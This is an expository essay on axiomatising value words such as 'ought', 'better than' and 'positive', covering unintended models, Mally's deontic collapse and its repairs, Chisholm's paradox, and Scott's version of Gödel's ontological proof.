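# Unintended models and absurd theorems in axioms for goodness and other value predicates

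## What it means to define a value word by axioms

A value predicate is a word or symbol that expresses a value, such as "good", "better than", "ought to be" or "positive". Since the 1920s logicians have tried to fix the meaning of such words the way mathematicians fix the meaning of "point" or "number", by writing down axioms, which are sentences accepted without proof, and working out what follows. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published the first such system for "ought" in 1926. The logician Kurt Gödel left one for "positive property" in a 1970 manuscript, as part of a proof that God exists, and others have written axioms for "better". Mally's project grew out of politics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally's Deontic Logic*, he noticed in 1919 that everybody was using the word "self-determination", tried to clarify it, and decided that the concept of ought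 needed a system of axioms before ethics could build on it.

Attempts to define value words by axioms have gone wrong in two ways. Some axioms are true of things that nobody would call good or better, and others have consequences that hardly anybody accepts, such as that whatever is the case ought to be the case. To see how either can happen, we first need to see how a list of sentences could define a word.

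### Implicit definition

An ordinary definition explains a new word in terms of old ones. For example, a rectangle is a parallelogram with a right angle. A theory's most basic words cannot all be defined this way, since the chain of definitions has to start somewhere. David Hilbert's *The Foundations of Geometry* (1950, first published in German in 1899) starts with "three distinct systems of things", calls them points, straight lines and planes, and gives axioms about how they relate without explaining what they are. Two distinct points always determine a straight line. If B lies between A and C, then B also lies between C and A. Of any three points on a line, exactly one lies between the other two. The last two belong to a group of axioms that, Hilbert wrote, "define the idea expressed by the word 'between'".

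Logicians call defining a word by axioms "implicit definition". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* gives a small example with two axioms: there are at least two points, and every point lies on at least two lines. Here "point", "line" and "lies on" are blanks that can be filled in different ways. If the points are two people, the lines are two committees, and "lies on" means "sits on", then the axioms are true when both people sit on both committees. The axioms define the pattern shared by all the ways of filling the blanks that make them true.

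In *On the Foundations of Geometry*, first published in German in 1903, Gottlob Frege (1960) objected that axioms can never settle what a word refers to. He complained that he could not tell from Hilbert's axioms whether his watch was a point. He compared Hilbert's system to a set of equations with several unknowns, with no guarantee that the equations had a solution, let alone only one.

Hilbert had already accepted that the solution was not unique. In a letter to Frege of December 1899, he wrote that his points might be any system of things, such as "love, law, chimney-sweep", provided the axioms held of them. Later logicians mostly followed Hilbert, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* (2007) they sidestepped Frege's objections. Having many solutions does little harm in geometry, because mathematicians want to study the pattern the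 solutions share. But if weight also satisfies the axioms for goodness, someone who asks what is good has not yet learned anything from them that is specific to goodness.

### Models, theorems and countermodels

A predicate is an expression that is true or false of things, such as "is a point" for single things or "is better than" for pairs. A theorem is a sentence that follows from the axioms by logic alone. A model is an interpretation of the symbols that makes all the axioms true. Proofs in Hilbert's sense depend only on the form of the sentences, so they remain valid when the symbols are reinterpreted, and every theorem is true in every model.

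Here are two axioms for "better than".

- **Transitivity:** if x is better than y, and y is better than z, then x is better than z.
- **Asymmetry:** if x is better than y, then y is not better than x.

Asymmetry implies the theorem that nothing is better than itself. If a were better than a, then by asymmetry a would not be better than a, which is a contradiction.

If we read "better than" as "heavier than", both axioms are true of three stones that weigh one, two and three kilograms. "Heavier than" is an unintended satisfier because it meets every condition but isn't the relation the axioms were meant to describe. "Worse than" is another, since reversing a transitive and asymmetric relation gives another one. The two axioms therefore do not even determine which end of the scale is good.

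The stones also show that the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them. One model is enough to show this, because any contradiction that followed would have to be true in the model, which is impossible. Hilbert showed in this way that his geometry is consistent if the theory of the real numbers is. He read "point" as a pair of numbers and checked that the axioms became truths about numbers.

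A model can also show that a statement does not follow from the axioms. For example, transitivity and asymmetry do not imply that, of any two things, one is better than the other. Suppose we read "better than" as "heavier than" and consider two stones of equal weight. Both axioms hold, but neither stone is heavier than the other, so the statement is false. The stones are a countermodel, which shows that the statement cannot be proved from the axioms. An unintended interpretation like this one, which has nothing to do with value, works as well for a countermodel as an intended one.

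However, sentences can be consistent in this sense even when their ordinary meanings conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of "Jones had a nightmare" and "Jones did not have a dream". If "Jones" stands for the number 7, "had a nightmare" for being prime and "had a dream" for being greater than 12, both sentences are true, so they are formally consistent. The same goes for "that was cruel" and "that was not bad in any respect". What someone knows about cruelty has no effect on a system's theorems until an axiom connects "cruel" to "bad".

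### Possible worlds, intension and extension

Gödel's axioms, unlike the two above, contain the words "necessarily" (written □) and "possibly" (◇). Logicians interpret these words using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A sentence is necessarily true at a world if it is true at every world that counts as possible from there (an "accessible" world), and possibly true if it is true at at least one accessible world. In S5, the standard logic for necessity in the strictest sense, one can let every world be accessible from every world.

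A model must now specify what is true at each world. Suppose there are two worlds, each accessible from both, and it is raining only at the second. At the second world, "it is raining" is true and "necessarily, it is raining" is false. This model is a countermodel to the principle that whatever is true is necessarily true, which logicians call modal collapse when it is a theorem. Modal logic alone does not prove the principle, so any proof of it in a system of value axioms must rely on those axioms.

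Worlds also let us distinguish two things that "a property" might mean. Christoph Benzmüller (2026), in *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, uses the example of the tallest person in the room. The concept, which picks out different people in different circumstances, is the property's intension. The set of people it picks out in one circumstance is its extension there. Formally, an intension is a function that assigns a set of individuals to each world. If it assigns the same set to every world, the property is rigid.

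Two properties have the same extension if they apply to the same things, but they differ in intension if they would apply to different things in some other possible world. Suppose that Ann is both the tallest and the most honest person in the room. If a taller but less honest guest had arrived, the two properties would apply to different people. If "positive" applies to extensions, either both properties are positive or neither is, because they have the same extension. If it applies to intensions, being the most honest can be positive even if being the tallest is not.

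### Filters and ultrafilters

An axiom system that sorts properties into the positive and the rest picks out a family of properties, and mathematicians have a ready vocabulary for well-behaved families of sets. Let there be three people, Ann, Ben and Carla, and consider families of groups drawn from them. A filter is a family that meets four conditions:

- it contains the group of everybody;
- it does not contain the empty group;
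- if it contains a group, it contains every larger group that includes that one;
- if it contains two groups, it contains their overlap.

These are not outlandish as conditions on positive properties. A property that everything has is positive, and one that nothing could have is not. Any property that a positive property entails is also positive, and so is the conjunction of two positive properties.

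The groups that include both Ann and Ben form a filter with two members, the pair and the whole trio. This filter contains neither the group of Ann alone nor its complement, Ben and Carla. An ultrafilter is a filter that, for every set, contains either the set or its complement, but not both. The four groups that include Ann form an ultrafilter. It is called principal because it consists of all the sets that contain one particular individual.

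With finitely many individuals, every ultrafilter is principal. Such an ultrafilter has only finitely many members, so their overlap is also a member and therefore not empty. If the overlap contained two people, say Ann and Ben, the ultrafilter would still have to contain either the group of Ann alone or the group of everyone else. The first would exclude Ben from the overlap and the second would exclude Ann, so the overlap contains exactly one person.

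When there are infinitely many individuals, there are also non-principal ultrafilters, whose members have no individual in common. Nobody can write one down in full. The proof that they exist relies on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory under which certain sets exist even though it gives no way to construct them.

When there are several worlds, Benzmüller imposes the ultrafilter conditions separately at each one. The family of positive properties may then differ from world to world, which the ordinary definition of an ultrafilter neither requires nor rules out. An author who wants the same properties to be positive in every world has to add that as an axiom.

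### Too weak and too strong

Axioms for a value word are too weak if they admit unintended satisfiers. "Heavier than", for example, satisfies the two axioms for "better than". Axioms are too strong if they have an absurd entailment, meaning a validly derived theorem that the system's authors or readers reject. In the extreme case, the axioms entail a contradiction, as Gödel's original axioms turned out to do. Inconsistent axioms have no model, and in classical logic they entail every sentence, including both "everything is good" and "nothing is good".

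Adding an axiom can only remove models and add theorems, while dropping one can only do the reverse. Adding an axiom to exclude an unintended model therefore risks producing an absurd theorem, and dropping an axiom to remove an absurd theorem risks admitting more unintended models. A system can also have both problems at once, so an intermediate set of axioms is not guaranteed to avoid either.

A third axiom for "better than" could be that, of any two different things, one is better than the other. Someone might want this so that every choice has an answer. But if two things are equally good, neither is better, so the axiom implies that no two different things are equally good. Even two new copies of the same novel could not be equally good, which most people will reject. The axiom also doesn't rule out reading "better than" as "heavier than", because the stones of one, two and three kilograms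 satisfy all three axioms under that reading.

A theorem is true in every model of the axioms. So if a theorem is false of the real relation of being better, that relation is not among the models, and every relation that does satisfy the axioms is an unintended one. This happened with Mally's axioms, which entail that A ought to be the case if and only if A is the case. Lokhorst (1999) points out that one can eliminate Mally's sign for "ought" by defining "it ought to be that A" as plain A.

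An absurd theorem is evidence against the axioms only for someone who is more confident that the theorem is false than that the axioms are true. Logic rules out accepting the axioms while rejecting the theorem, but one could give up the axioms or accept the theorem, and a strange result may be a discovery. Mally kept his axioms. By Lokhorst's count, Mally himself classed thirteen of thirty-five theorems as strange, but he defended them because he thought he had found a notion of "correct willing", willing in accordance with the facts, that people should not confuse with everyday obligation. The mathematician Karl Menger replied in 1939 that the equivalence of "A" and "A ought to be" contradicts both the ordinary use of "ought" and some of Mally's own remarks about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that almost all later logicians of obligation have agreed with Menger. They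 seem right to, since Mally's axioms imply that every murder that happens ought to happen, and it is hard to imagine an abstract principle about "ought" that deserves more confidence than the denial of that claim. Gödel's axioms are a less clear-cut case. They imply that every truth is a necessary truth, but some scholars hold that Gödel did not regard this as a defect, and a reader who already believes that nothing could have been otherwise has no reason to count it against the axioms.

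## Mally's axioms for "ought" and their collapse into fact

In *The Basic Laws of Ought* (1926), Mally aimed for "an exact system of pure ethics", and more than half of the book sets out that system. Later readers mostly ignored the ethics and studied its underlying axioms, which belong to deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

In Mally's system, "ought" applies to states of affairs rather than to actions, so "Ann ought to apologise" becomes "it ought to be the case that Ann apologises". He also read his sign for "ought" as "I want it to be the case that", because he took the laws of ought to be the laws of correct willing, which is willing what ought to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denied that a similar logic of wishing was possible. Someone who wills an end has to will what follows from it, but people can wish for something pleasant without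 wishing for its unpleasant consequences.

### The material conditional and the five laws

Mally added his axioms to the classical propositional logic of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. In that logic "if A then B", written A → B, is the material conditional, which is false only when A is true and B is false. It is therefore true whenever A is false, and also whenever B is true. "If Paris is in Japan, then seven is a prime number" is true for both reasons, although Paris has nothing to do with prime numbers.

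Mally wrote !A for "A ought to be the case", where modern logicians write OA. He defined "A requires B" as A → OB, that is, "if A is the case, then B ought to be the case". He also used the constant U for "the unconditionally obligatory". Below, ¬ means "not", & means "and", and ↔ means "if and only if".

| Law | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| I | If A requires B, and B implies C, then A requires C. | ((A → OB) & (B → C)) → (A → OC) |
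| II | If A requires B and A requires C, then A requires B and C together. | ((A → OB) & (A → OC)) → (A → O(B & C)) |
| III | A requires B if and only if it ought to be that, if A, then B. | (A → OB) ↔ O(A → B) |
| IV | The unconditionally obligatory ought to be. | OU |
| V | The unconditionally obligatory does not require its own negation. | ¬(U → O¬U) |

Mally supported Law I by saying that if something ought to be under a certain condition, then all its consequences ought to be under that condition too. This sounds reasonable for logical consequences, but the material conditional covers much more than those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Suppose that if John has stolen, he ought to go to jail. John is ill, and he will in fact die if he goes to jail. Law I implies that if John has stolen, he ought to die. The same result follows even if his illness has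 nothing to do with jail. If John is going to die next week whatever happens, then "if John goes to jail, he will die" is true simply because its second part is true.

For Mally, Law II expressed a difference between willing and wishing. I can wish to spend August in Norway and also wish to spend it in Spain without wishing to do both, but to turn these wishes into a rational will I have to give one of them up. The law is plausible to anyone who thinks obligations never conflict.

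Mally justified Law III only by its convenience, in that it lets a proof replace a conditional requirement with an unconditional one. The law's two sides are not equivalent in ordinary language. Suppose Ann's house is not on fire. Then "if Ann's house is on fire, her neighbours ought to cheer" is true as a material conditional, because its first part is false. Law III turns this into "it ought to be that, if Ann's house is on fire, her neighbours cheer", a claim about how things should be that nobody would infer from the absence of a fire.

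Mally added Law IV to guarantee that something ought to be, since the first three laws only imply that if one thing ought to be, then so should another. He wrote the law as "there is a U such that OU", but he treats U everywhere else as the name of a particular state of affairs, so commentators since Menger have replaced this with OU.

Mally wanted Law V to exclude contradictory norms. People do issue such norms, just as they make contradictory judgements, but no rational "ought" corresponds to them. Law V also implies that U, the unconditionally obligatory, is actually the case, because it denies the material conditional U → O¬U, which is false only if U is true. Replacing Law V with the simpler axiom ¬O¬U, "it is not the case that U ought not to be", doesn't avoid this, because that axiom implies Law V when combined with Laws I and III, or I and IV.

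### The proof that A is equivalent to "A ought to be"

Let P be any statement, such as that the train is late. The first half of the proof shows that if P is the case, then P ought to be the case. Here is the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with U substituted for one of its letters.

1. P → (U → P). If P is true, then any conditional that ends in P is true.
2. OU → OU. Every statement implies itself.
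3. ((OU → OU) & (U → P)) → (OU → OP). This is Law I, with OU, U and P in place of A, B and C.
4. P → (OU → OP). If P is true, then line 1 gives us U → P, line 2 gives us OU → OU, and line 3 takes us from these to OU → OP.
5. OU. This is Law IV.
6. P → OP. This follows from lines 4 and 5.

U ought to be, and U "implies" that the train is late simply because the train is late. By Law I, the train's lateness is then obligatory too, because something obligatory implies it.

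The second half shows that if P ought to be the case, then P is the case.

1. ((U → OP) & (P → ¬U)) → (U → O¬U). This is Law I again, with U, P and ¬U in place of A, B and C.
2. ¬(U → O¬U). This is Law V.
3. ¬((U → OP) & (P → ¬U)). Line 2 denies what the conjunction in line 1 would imply, so the conjunction is false.
4. OP → P. Suppose that OP were true and P false. Then U → OP would be true because its second part is true, and P → ¬U would be true because its first part is false. Line 3 rules out that both are true.

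Together the two halves give P ↔ OP, the deontic collapse. If the train ought to be on time, it is on time.

Laws I and IV are enough for the first half. Laws I and III are also enough, because Law III turns the trivial OP → OP into O(OP → P), "it ought to be that if P ought to be then P is", which can serve as U in the proof. The second half needs only Laws I and V. The whole collapse therefore follows from I, IV and V, or from I, III and V.

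Centrone (2013), in *Notes on Mally's deontic logic and the collapse of "seinsollen" and "sein"*, investigated which axioms are responsible for the collapse. Two simple countermodels show that Law V is needed to prove OP → P, and that Law III or IV is needed to prove P → OP. If O is true of every statement, so that everything is obligatory, Laws I to IV hold but OP → P fails whenever P is false. If O is true of no statement, so that nothing is obligatory, and U is some truth, then Laws I, II and V hold but P → OP fails whenever P is true.

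The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy blames Laws I and III in particular. Law I appears in both of the sufficient sets, whereas dropping Law III alone would leave I, IV and V in place. But Law III also causes trouble when logical truths are treated as obligatory. "If the train is late, the train is late" is true however things turn out, so it ought to be the case. Law III converts this directly into "if the train is late, then it ought to be late". Any system that treats logical truths as obligatory and keeps Law III therefore produces the first half of the collapse.

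### Reading "ought to be" as "is"

We can check that the axioms are consistent by erasing every O. Let OA mean simply A, and let U be any logical truth, such as "it is raining or it is not raining". The five laws become:

- **Law I:** if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
- **Law II:** if A implies B and A implies C, then A implies B and C.
- **Law III:** A implies B if and only if A implies B.
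- **Law IV:** it is raining or it is not raining.
- **Law V:** a logical truth does not imply its own negation.

All five are truths of propositional logic, so the axioms are consistent. In *Ernst Mally’s Deontik (1926)*, Lokhorst (1999) calls the role of Mally's operator "purely decorative".

Many axiom systems have both a trivial interpretation like this one and the one their author intended. Mally's axioms have only the trivial interpretation, because A ↔ OA is a theorem. Whatever ought to be the case in a model is therefore the case in it, so no model contains a broken promise that someone ought to have kept.

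### Mally's surprise and Menger's verdict

Mally called thirteen of his theorems surprising, including the theorem that U is equivalent to any logical truth. He wrote that this theorem and its counterpart for the unconditionally forbidden seemed to identify being obligatory with being the case. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross reported the result in *Imperatives and Logic* as "was sein soll, ist Tatsache" (what ought to be is fact). But the formula A ↔ OA does not occur in Mally's book.

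Lokhorst and Goble (2004), in *Mally's Deontic Logic*, show that Mally was often surprised by the wrong formulas. He read one theorem as "the facts ought to be the case", but the formula means only that logical truths ought to be. The claim he had in mind is A → OA, which in his notation is the theorem "A requires A". He listed that theorem too, but did not mark it as surprising. He took another theorem to mean that if something forbidden is the case, then anything ought to be. He found the special case in which the forbidden requires the forbidden less strange, because one might use it to justify retaliation and revenge.

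Mally defends the system as a description of correct willing, but this is hard to reconcile with his introduction, where he writes that a will can fail to reach its goal and still deserve recognition as right. If whatever ought to be is the case, and correct willing is willing what ought to be, then a correct will always reaches its goal.

The book had a cool reception. John Laird, reviewing it for *Mind* in 1926, called many of the deductions "amazingly obtuse and irrelevant". Menger was the first to state the collapse as a formula, in 1939, and he used one of Mally's own examples against him. Mally had correctly observed that "q ought to be or r ought to be" differs from "it ought to be that q or r". For example, it may be that Ann or Ben ought to feed the cat, although neither of them in particular ought to. In Mally's system the two statements are equivalent, because each is equivalent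 to "q or r". This objection doesn't depend on any view about which facts are good, so the appeal to a special notion of correct willing doesn't answer it.

According to Lokhorst and Goble, a generally accepted minimum requirement for a deontic logic is that it proves neither A → OA nor OA → A.

### Three ways to repair the system

Menger blamed the classical logic under the axioms. Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen later suggested replacing the material conditional with a strict one, on which "if A then B" means that it is impossible for A to be true and B false. This blocks line 1 of the first half of the proof, because the train's being late does not make it impossible for U to hold while the train is not late. However, Lokhorst and Goble found a longer proof of A → OA that works with the strict conditional. It relies on the principle, included in all the usual modal logics, that every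 conditional strictly implies every logical truth of the form "if C then C".

Relevance logic goes further. It rejects a conditional whose two parts have nothing to do with each other, even if the second part is a logical truth. If we add Mally's five laws to the relevance logic R, neither half of the collapse is provable. Lokhorst and Goble compared the result with Mally's expectations, counting a mismatch whenever the new system fails to prove something that he accepted without surprise, or proves something that surprised him. They found twelve. (Lokhorst's earlier paper translated some of the formulas differently and found agreement on 25 of 35 theorems, against 22 for Mally's original system.)

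The relevance version resembles a system by Alan Ross Anderson, who defined "A ought to be" as "if A is not the case, then the bad thing happens". According to the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, Menger had already proposed something similar for commands in 1939, with "something unpleasant will happen" as the sanction.

I doubt that relevance is the real issue, though.

Law I is still an axiom of this system, and in the case of the sick thief there is a connection between going to jail and dying. If that connection is enough for a relevant "if", it still follows that John ought to die. The axioms no longer force "ought to be" to mean "is", but they still allow that reading, since Lokhorst proved that if we erase every O, each theorem of the relevance version becomes a theorem of R.

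A second repair uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. In this logic "not not A" is weaker than A, since showing that A cannot be refuted does not prove A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version by Lokhorst that keeps all but one of Mally's theorems and blocks OA → A. In this version, OA is equivalent to "not not A". Because A implies "not not A", A → OA remains a theorem, so whatever happens still ought to happen. If an act is permitted when there is no obligation to the contrary, as permission is usually defined, then everything permitted is also obligatory.

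Lokhorst (2016), in *An Alternative Intuitionistic Version of Mally's Deontic Logic*, removed from an earlier version of the logic the principle that A or not A ought to be the case, which Mally had never stated. The new version loses five of Mally's formulas but still proves A → OA. Apart from the constant U, the earlier version coincides with a form of "lax logic", which engineers use to verify digital circuits and in which the operator means roughly "correct up to constraints" rather than "ought".

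The third repair keeps classical logic and changes the laws. Lokhorst and Goble take "requires" as a basic notion instead of defining it as A → OB, and they replace Law I with a rule: if B → C is provable, then "A requires B" implies "A requires C". This solves the problem of the sick thief, because the rule does not apply to "if John goes to jail, he will die", which is true but not logically provable. Centrone gets much the same result by keeping Mally's definition of "requires", turning Law I into a rule and dropping Law III. Apart from the constant U, both systems amount to what logicians now call standard deontic logic.

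| System | Proves A → OA | Proves OA → A | Mismatches with Mally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mally's original | yes | yes | 13 |
| Relevance logic | no | no | 12 |
| Intuitionistic logic, first version | yes | no | 14 |
| Changed laws | no | no | 20 |

The counts of 12 and 20 come from Lokhorst and Goble. The other two follow from the lists of theorems. Mally's own system proves all thirteen theorems that surprised him, and the intuitionistic version proves the same thirteen but fails to prove one that did not surprise him. By this measure standard deontic logic is the worst of the four, because it fails to prove ten formulas that Mally found plausible and still proves ten that he found surprising. But one of the ten "plausible" formulas is Law I, and the remaining surprising theorems are mostly harmless without Law I and the old definition of "requires". The count measures agreement with Mally's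 judgments, and he had accepted half of the collapse without noticing. As an account of "ought", the third repair is the best, because it removes the inference that went wrong in the case of the thief.

### What standard deontic logic still proves

Standard deontic logic adds three principles to classical logic. First, whatever is provable ought to be the case. Second, if it ought to be that A implies B, and A ought to be the case, then B ought to be the case. Third, A and not-A are never both obligatory. In terms of possible worlds, OA ("it ought to be that A") is true at a world if A is true at every world that is ideal relative to it, and every world has at least one such ideal world.

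With ideal worlds, what ought to be the case can differ from what is the case. If people lie in the actual world but nobody lies in the ideal ones, then people lie although they ought not to, so both halves of the collapse fail. The repaired axioms therefore avoid the absurd theorem, but many more unintended meanings of O satisfy them than satisfied the original axioms. For example, they are true if O means "tomorrow it will be the case that", because logical truths will hold tomorrow, what follows from tomorrow's facts will hold tomorrow, and no statement will be both true and false tomorrow.

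It has some odd theorems of its own. If A → B is provable, then so is OA → OB. This inheritance rule is what remains of Law I, and two of the best-known puzzles come from it.

Ross's paradox applies the inheritance rule to an obligation to post a letter. "The letter is posted" logically implies "the letter is posted or burned", so if it ought to be that you post the letter, then it ought to be that you post it or burn it. This sounds as though burning the letter would be a way of doing your duty. The usual reply is that the conclusion is true but misleading. We normally say "post it or burn it" only if either will do, so listeners assume that either will, but the formula doesn't include that assumption. Someone who burns the letter makes the disjunction true but still violates the original obligation to post it. This reply seems right as long as we keep the original obligation in view, but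 someone instructed only to post the letter or burn it could comply by burning it.

The Good Samaritan paradox concerns what an obligation presupposes. Suppose somebody has robbed Ben and Ann ought to help him. We might write this as "it ought to be that somebody has robbed Ben and Ann helps him". The textbook chapter *Deontic Logic* derives the paradox from the inheritance rule: if p and q together ought to be, then q ought to be. It follows that it ought to be that somebody has robbed Ben. The best-known reply is that the robbery is a circumstance in which Ann has an obligation, not part of what she is obliged to bring about, so we should write "somebody has robbed Ben, and it ought to be that Ann helps him". This doesn't imply anything about whether the robbery ought to have happened.

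That reply is convincing for Ben, but a later puzzle, the gentle murder, is harder to rewrite. Nobody ought to kill, but anyone who does kill ought to do it gently. Suppose that someone does kill. If it follows that she ought to kill gently, then she ought to kill, since killing gently implies killing. The killing cannot simply be moved outside the obligation, because it is part of the act that the obligation describes. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) ties each obligation to factual assumptions. It derives the obligation to kill gently from the assumption that she kills, while the obligation not to kill holds without any assumptions.

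One can also reject the inheritance rule, as *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) does. In its logic, an obligation to bring about p and q together does not imply an obligation to bring about q. Only statements that could be either true or false can be obligatory, so logical truths no longer are. But the logic also blocks the step from "p or q ought to be" and "q ought not to be" to "p ought to be". If you ought to pay by card or in cash, and you ought not to pay in cash, most people would conclude that you ought to pay by card.

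### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963, the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a four-sentence puzzle about what we ought to do once we have done something wrong.

1. It ought to be that a certain man goes to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

These four statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Let g stand for "he goes" and t for "he tells them". The natural translations are Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t and ¬g. The first two imply Ot (he ought to tell them), and the last two imply O¬t (he ought not to tell them). In standard deontic logic these cannot both be true, so an ordinary description of a man neglecting his duty becomes a contradiction.

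Changing the translation makes the sentences consistent but no longer independent. If we write the second sentence as g → Ot, it follows from the fourth, because a material conditional with a false first part is true. If we write the third as O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from the first by the inheritance rule. Mally's Law III makes these two ways of writing a conditional obligation equivalent. Standard deontic logic has to distinguish them, and it cannot represent Chisholm's story with either one or with a mixture of the two.

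Allowing conflicting obligations does not help much either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* notes that if we drop only the principle against conflicts, a single conflict still makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. It also discusses a variant in which you ought to keep a promise and ought to apologise if you break it. If you do break it, the logic implies that you ought to both keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it.

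One of the most popular replies takes "B ought to be, given A" as a basic notion instead of building conditional obligations out of "if" and "ought". On a common reading, this is true if B holds in the best of the worlds where A holds. In the best worlds overall, the man goes and tells his neighbours. In the best of the worlds where he stays at home, he does not tell them. All four sentences can then be true, and none follows from the others. But we can no longer automatically infer "he ought not to tell them" from "he ought not to tell them, given that he does not go" and "he does not go", since that would bring the contradiction back. A man who has stayed at home presumably wants to know what to do now, and he cannot work that out from a conditional obligation alone.

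Carmo and Jones (2002) tried to recover such advice by distinguishing ideal from actual obligations. Ideally, the man ought to go and tell his neighbours he is coming. Once it is settled that he will not go, his actual obligation is not to tell them. These obligations do not contradict each other because they involve different kinds of "ought". However, Carmo and Jones count it as settled that he will not go if he has decided not to, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes it too easy to get rid of an obligation. While he still has time to go, he can change his mind, and it seems that he still ought to go. On their account, deciding to stay at home replaces that obligation with one not to tell his neighbours he is coming.

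## Gödel's axioms for positive properties and their hidden contradiction

Gödel used axioms for an undefined word, "positive", to argue that God exists. The word applies to properties, such as being honest or knowing everything, whereas Mally's undefined word, "ought", applies to states of affairs.

Gödel's proof is an ontological argument, one that tries to derive God's existence from the concept of God alone. Anselm of Canterbury gave the first famous one in the eleventh century. In the seventeenth, René Descartes argued that God by definition has every perfection and that existence is a perfection. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz saw that this argument assumes all perfections are compatible. If some excluded others, nothing could have them all. Leibniz tried to prove that they are compatible, and Gödel wanted to derive this from axioms.

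### How the proof reached print

Gödel knew about ontological arguments from his student days. Kanckos and Lethen (2019), in *The Development of Gödel's Ontological Proof*, describe lecture notes from 1925 in which he wrote "ontological proof" under Anselm's name. The earliest version of his own proof dates from about 1941. Kanckos and Lethen transcribed three early versions from his shorthand, all older than the well-known manuscript, which Gödel dated 10 February 1970.

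In the spring of 1970 Gödel thought he was dying, and he asked the logician Dana Scott to look after some of his papers in confidence. Scott soon presented a slightly altered version of Gödel's ontological proof in a seminar at Princeton without asking Gödel, and word spread quickly. Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, call this "very unprofessional", and Scott is still embarrassed by it. Gödel lived until 1978 but never published the proof. The economist Oskar Morgenstern wrote in his diary in August 1970 that Gödel was satisfied with it but feared people would think he actually believed in God, when he was only carrying out a logical investigation. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel published Scott's version and Gödel's manuscript in 1987.

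### What "positive" means

Gödel explained in the manuscript that he meant "positive" in the "moral aesthetic sense", independently of how the world happens to be. He added that it could also mean "pure attribution", as opposed to privation, the lack of something.

Koons (2005), in *Sobel on Gödel's Ontological Proof*, explains that on the moral-aesthetic reading, a property is positive if having it is compatible with being perfect. Honesty would then be positive and cruelty would not.

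The "pure attribution" reading defines positive properties in terms of elementary ones, which are not built out of other properties. We can write any property built from elementary ones as a list of alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative combines elementary properties and negations of them. Logicians call this a disjunctive normal form. Gödel requires at least one alternative to contain no "not". If wisdom and kindness are elementary, "wise, or not kind" meets this condition because of its first alternative, but "wise and not kind" does not. Equivalently, a property is positive in this sense if something that had every elementary property would have it too.

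The two readings coincide if every defect is a lack of something, as blindness is a lack of sight. Koons traces this view to the Neoplatonic and Augustinian tradition and finds it reasonably plausible. The view is less plausible for pain, which seems to be more than a lack of comfort.

Neither explanation is part of the formal system. "Positive" is the system's only undefined term apart from logical vocabulary, so the axioms define it implicitly, as Hilbert's axioms for geometry define "point". On the moral-aesthetic reading, Gödel's axioms describe what makes a property good.

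### Scott's axioms and definitions

Here is Scott's version in the form used by Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel Paleo in *Computer-Assisted Analysis of the Anderson-Hájek Ontological Controversy*, with some letters changed. P(F) means "F is positive", ¬F is the property of not having F, ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". F and H stand for any properties, understood as intensions.

| | In words | In symbols |
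|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | Of a property and its negation, exactly one is positive. | P(¬F) ↔ ¬P(F) |
| Axiom 2 | If F is positive, and necessarily everything that has F has H, then H is positive. | (P(F) & □∀x(F(x) → H(x))) → P(H) |
| Definition 1 | A thing is Godlike if and only if it has every positive property. | G(x) ↔ ∀F(P(F) → F(x)) |
| Axiom 3 | Being Godlike is positive. | P(G) |
| Axiom 4 | If a property is positive, it is necessarily positive. | P(F) → □P(F) |
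| Definition 2 | F is an essence of x if and only if x has F, and F necessarily implies every property that x has. | F Ess x ↔ (F(x) & ∀H(H(x) → □∀y(F(y) → H(y)))) |
| Definition 3 | x exists necessarily if and only if, for every essence of x, there is necessarily something that has it. | NE(x) ↔ ∀F(F Ess x → □∃yF(y)) |
| Axiom 5 | Necessary existence is positive. | P(NE) |

Axiom 1 leaves no room for neutral properties. Having an even number of hairs and not having an even number both seem compatible with perfection, so both would be positive if compatibility were enough. If a property is positive only when perfection requires it, neither is. C. Anthony Anderson raised the first of these objections. Koons replies that if being good and having being are the same, then either a property or its negation must involve some lack, but it is hard to see which one does in the case of hairs. Gödel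 considered dropping half of this axiom. In a note quoted in *On the Maximality of Positive Properties and Modal Collapse* (Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller, 2026), he describes positive properties as "purely good" and remarks that we need not assume that either a property or its negation is always positive. The axiom is safer on the "pure attribution" reading, because something that had every elementary property would either have an even number of hairs or not.

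Axiom 2 is the counterpart of the inheritance rule in deontic logic. If knowing everything is positive, then so is knowing that seven is prime. The axiom has odd results like those of the deontic rule. If honesty is positive, for example, then so is being honest or cruel. The axiom also makes being identical to oneself positive, because every property implies it, and Gödel gave this as an example of a positive property. Everything is identical to itself, including a stone, so a positive property need not distinguish good things from others.

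On the "pure attribution" reading, Axiom 2 also requires the elementary properties to be compatible, meaning that they can occur together, which is what Leibniz set out to prove. Suppose that being red all over and being green all over were both elementary, and therefore positive. Being red all over necessarily implies not being green all over, so Axiom 2 would make not being green all over positive too, although it is only a negation. According to Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller, Gödel dealt with this by building positive properties from simple ones that are independent of each other. This approach depends on whether such simple properties exist, which the axioms don't help to answer.

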